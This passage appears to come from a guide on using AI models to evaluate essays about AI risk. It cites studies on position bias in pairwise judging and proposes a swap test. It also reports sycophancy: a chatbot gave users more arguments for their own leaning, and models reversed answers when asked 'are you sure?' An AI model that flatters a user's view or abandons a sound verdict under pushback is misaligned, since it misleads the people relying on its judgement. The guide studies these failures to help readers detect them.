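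*Reliability without Validity* (Norman, Rivera and Hughes, 2026) tested 21 models from nine companies. The researchers showed each pair of texts in both orders, so an unbiased model would choose each position half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 was within half a percentage point of that, Gemini 3.1 Pro was 4 points away and GPT-5.4 was 8 points away. Qwen 3 8B, a small model, was 19 points away. The models' built-in reasoning was switched off, so some models may do better in ordinary use.

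Legal disputes are closer to the argument over AI risk. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) used 15 cases on which real appeal judges had disagreed. Models read an argument for each side and picked a winner, then did the same with the order reversed. The table shows some of the 20 set-ups.

| Model | Verdict changed when the order was reversed | First side won |
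|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 11% | 51% |
| GPT-5.1, medium reasoning | 17% | 51% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5, longer thinking | 18% | 44% |
| DeepSeek 3.1, reasoning | 24% | 57% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 35% | 35% |
| GPT-5 nano, minimal reasoning | 58% | 51% |

A model can be unreliable even if it favours neither position overall. GPT-5 nano chose the first side about half the time, but it changed its verdict more often than it would have by choosing at random.

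Some of these changes may have nothing to do with order, because models don't always give the same answer to the same question. With no arguments to read, Gemini 3.1 Pro gave its usual verdict on a case 92% of the time. Two such answers would disagree up to 15% of the time (2 × 0.92 × 0.08), so inconsistency could explain its 11% change rate. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave its usual verdict 97% of the time, which implies at most 6% disagreement, so order probably explains much of its 18% change rate.

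A model's results on one task are also a poor guide to its results on another. Norman and colleagues found only a modest position bias in Claude Haiku 4.5. In *BayesJudge* (2026), which tested models on summaries of texts, the same model gave conflicting verdicts on 908 comparisons when the order was swapped, and in 794 of them it chose the second text both times. *LLMAdBench* (2026) reports that when eight models judged answers containing advertising, an average of 31% of their verdicts changed after a swap, and the best model's rate was 24%. Companies have released newer models since most of these tests, so our reader should test her chosen model on the essays she has.

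### The swap test

To check whether the order of two essays affects a model's judgement, a reviewer asks the model which essay better supports its own conclusion. She then starts a new conversation, reverses the essays and asks again. If the model picks the same essay both times, she keeps the verdict. Otherwise she records that the model gave no stable verdict.

Asking a model again with the texts in the same order does not reveal position bias, because a model that always picks the first text will keep giving the same answer until someone changes the order. Qwen 3 8B almost always repeated its earlier answers, although it had the strongest position bias of the 21 models.

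A model that guesses at random will pass a single swap half the time, so one pass is weak evidence that a verdict is reliable. If she asks twice in each order and keeps the verdict only when all four answers agree, random guessing will pass one time in eight. She should also report how many verdicts she discarded. They probably include the closest comparisons, and leaving them out without comment would make the model seem more certain than it was.

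A verdict that stays the same when the essays are swapped may still reflect good writing more than good reasoning. Suttle and Lillis used four AI advocates of different ability and randomly assigned the side each one argued. The strongest advocate beat the weakest in 63% to more than 90% of cases, depending on the judge. Swapping the order can't correct for this, but giving the judging model plain versions of both essays might help.

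*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) reports that models choosing a score from a list can also favour certain positions. Rotating the list removes that bias, but it made the scores detectably closer to human scores in only 8 of 12 comparisons, mostly for models that had been strongly biased.

### Models that agree with the user

If a reader tells a model that she is worried about AI, it will probably give her more reasons to worry. In an experiment with 1,500 people, Conlon and Schwardmann (*AI Sycophancy and Decisions*, 2026) had participants state which way they were leaning on a decision and then discuss it with a chatbot. The chatbot gave 63% more arguments for the participant's leaning than against it. This was typical of the 54 other models they checked.

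Surprisingly, the conversations brought people who leaned in opposite directions closer together, by 0.22 standard deviations compared with people who had no conversation. The chatbot's information apparently had more effect than its flattery, and making it more agreeable reduced the benefit. So a conversation with a model needn't entrench our reader's view, but she shouldn't conclude that her side has more reasons by counting the ones it gives her.

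A reviewer can avoid some of the slant in a model's answers by not mentioning their P(doom), their mood or which essay they prefer, and by asking for the three strongest reasons on each side. *Are You Sure You're Sure?* (2026) notes that phrasing a view as a question instead of an assertion substantially changes how much a model appears to agree with it.

Arguing with the model is a poor way to test its verdict. The same paper cites a study in which ten models reversed 46% of their answers when asked "are you sure?" Suttle and Lillis found that Claude Sonnet 4.5, with longer thinking, switched sides in 11% of cases when it read an argument against its earlier decision in a fresh conversation, and in 55% when the conversation included that decision. GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3.1 Pro rarely switched in either case. Putting an objection in a new conversation is a better way to see how a model responds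 to it.

### Asking a model for a neutral restatement

Our reader could ask a model to inform her without trying to persuade her. *Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, November 2026) suggests that this may not make the answer any less persuasive. Participants described a conspiracy theory they believed, rated their confidence in it from 0 to 100, discussed it with an AI model, and then rated their confidence again. The table shows results from the first experiment, which had 1,290 participants across all its versions.

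| Instruction to the model | Average fall in belief |
|---|---|
| Persuade | 10.9 points |
| Inform rather than persuade | 11.6 points |
| Persuade as briefly as possible | 13.8 points |
| Persuade without evidence or reasoning | 3.8 points |

Removing the aim of persuading didn't detectably weaken the effect, while removing evidence and reasoning cut it by about two-thirds. Most of the effect therefore appears to have come from facts, though the version without evidence and reasoning removed facts, sources and logical argument together. The experiment couldn't reliably detect differences smaller than about 6 or 7 points, so the aim of persuading may still have contributed a little.

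If facts drive the effect, the choice of facts matters more than the tone. A model's text can be calm and contain nothing false, yet still move our reader a long way by adding evidence for only one side. That evidence could improve her estimate if it is good and new to her, but the text would no longer be a restatement of the essay.

Costello and colleagues didn't test a neutral restatement, because even their "inform" instruction asked the model to explain which claims were true or false and what this meant for the theory as a whole. They also studied conspiracy theories, and clear evidence contradicts many of the popular ones. The model always argued against the participant's belief. Nobody has comparable evidence about whether AI will cause a catastrophe, and a model could find accurate facts to support either side.

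Our reader should therefore ask only for a numbered list of the essay's premises and its conclusion in plain words, with no new evidence, no missing steps and no verdict. She should use the same instruction for both essays, in separate conversations. She should also check each list against the original, because models sometimes change an argument when they reword it, as they did in the study of emotional fallacies.

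### The company behind the model

Most of the models she might use to assess AI risk come from companies that make money from AI. A company might train its model to be reassuring, because alarm could bring regulation or drive away customers. It might also train its model to describe the danger as serious, if the company presents itself as the careful developer or wants its technology to seem powerful. Either bias could be unintentional. None of the experiments above tested whether models' answers favour their makers' views of AI risk, so she doesn't know how much bias to correct for.

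Asking models from two companies helps with faults that differ between the models, such as position bias. It doesn't remove any bias from an interest that both companies share, and the models' agreement shouldn't count as two independent opinions. A group that publishes a review should list the models it used, their makers and the exact instructions it gave them.

The conflict matters least when people can check the answer themselves. For example, our reader can look through an essay to check a model's claim that the essay doesn't support its third premise. But she has no way to check a model's estimate that P(doom) is 15%, so she should leave that number out of the group's average.
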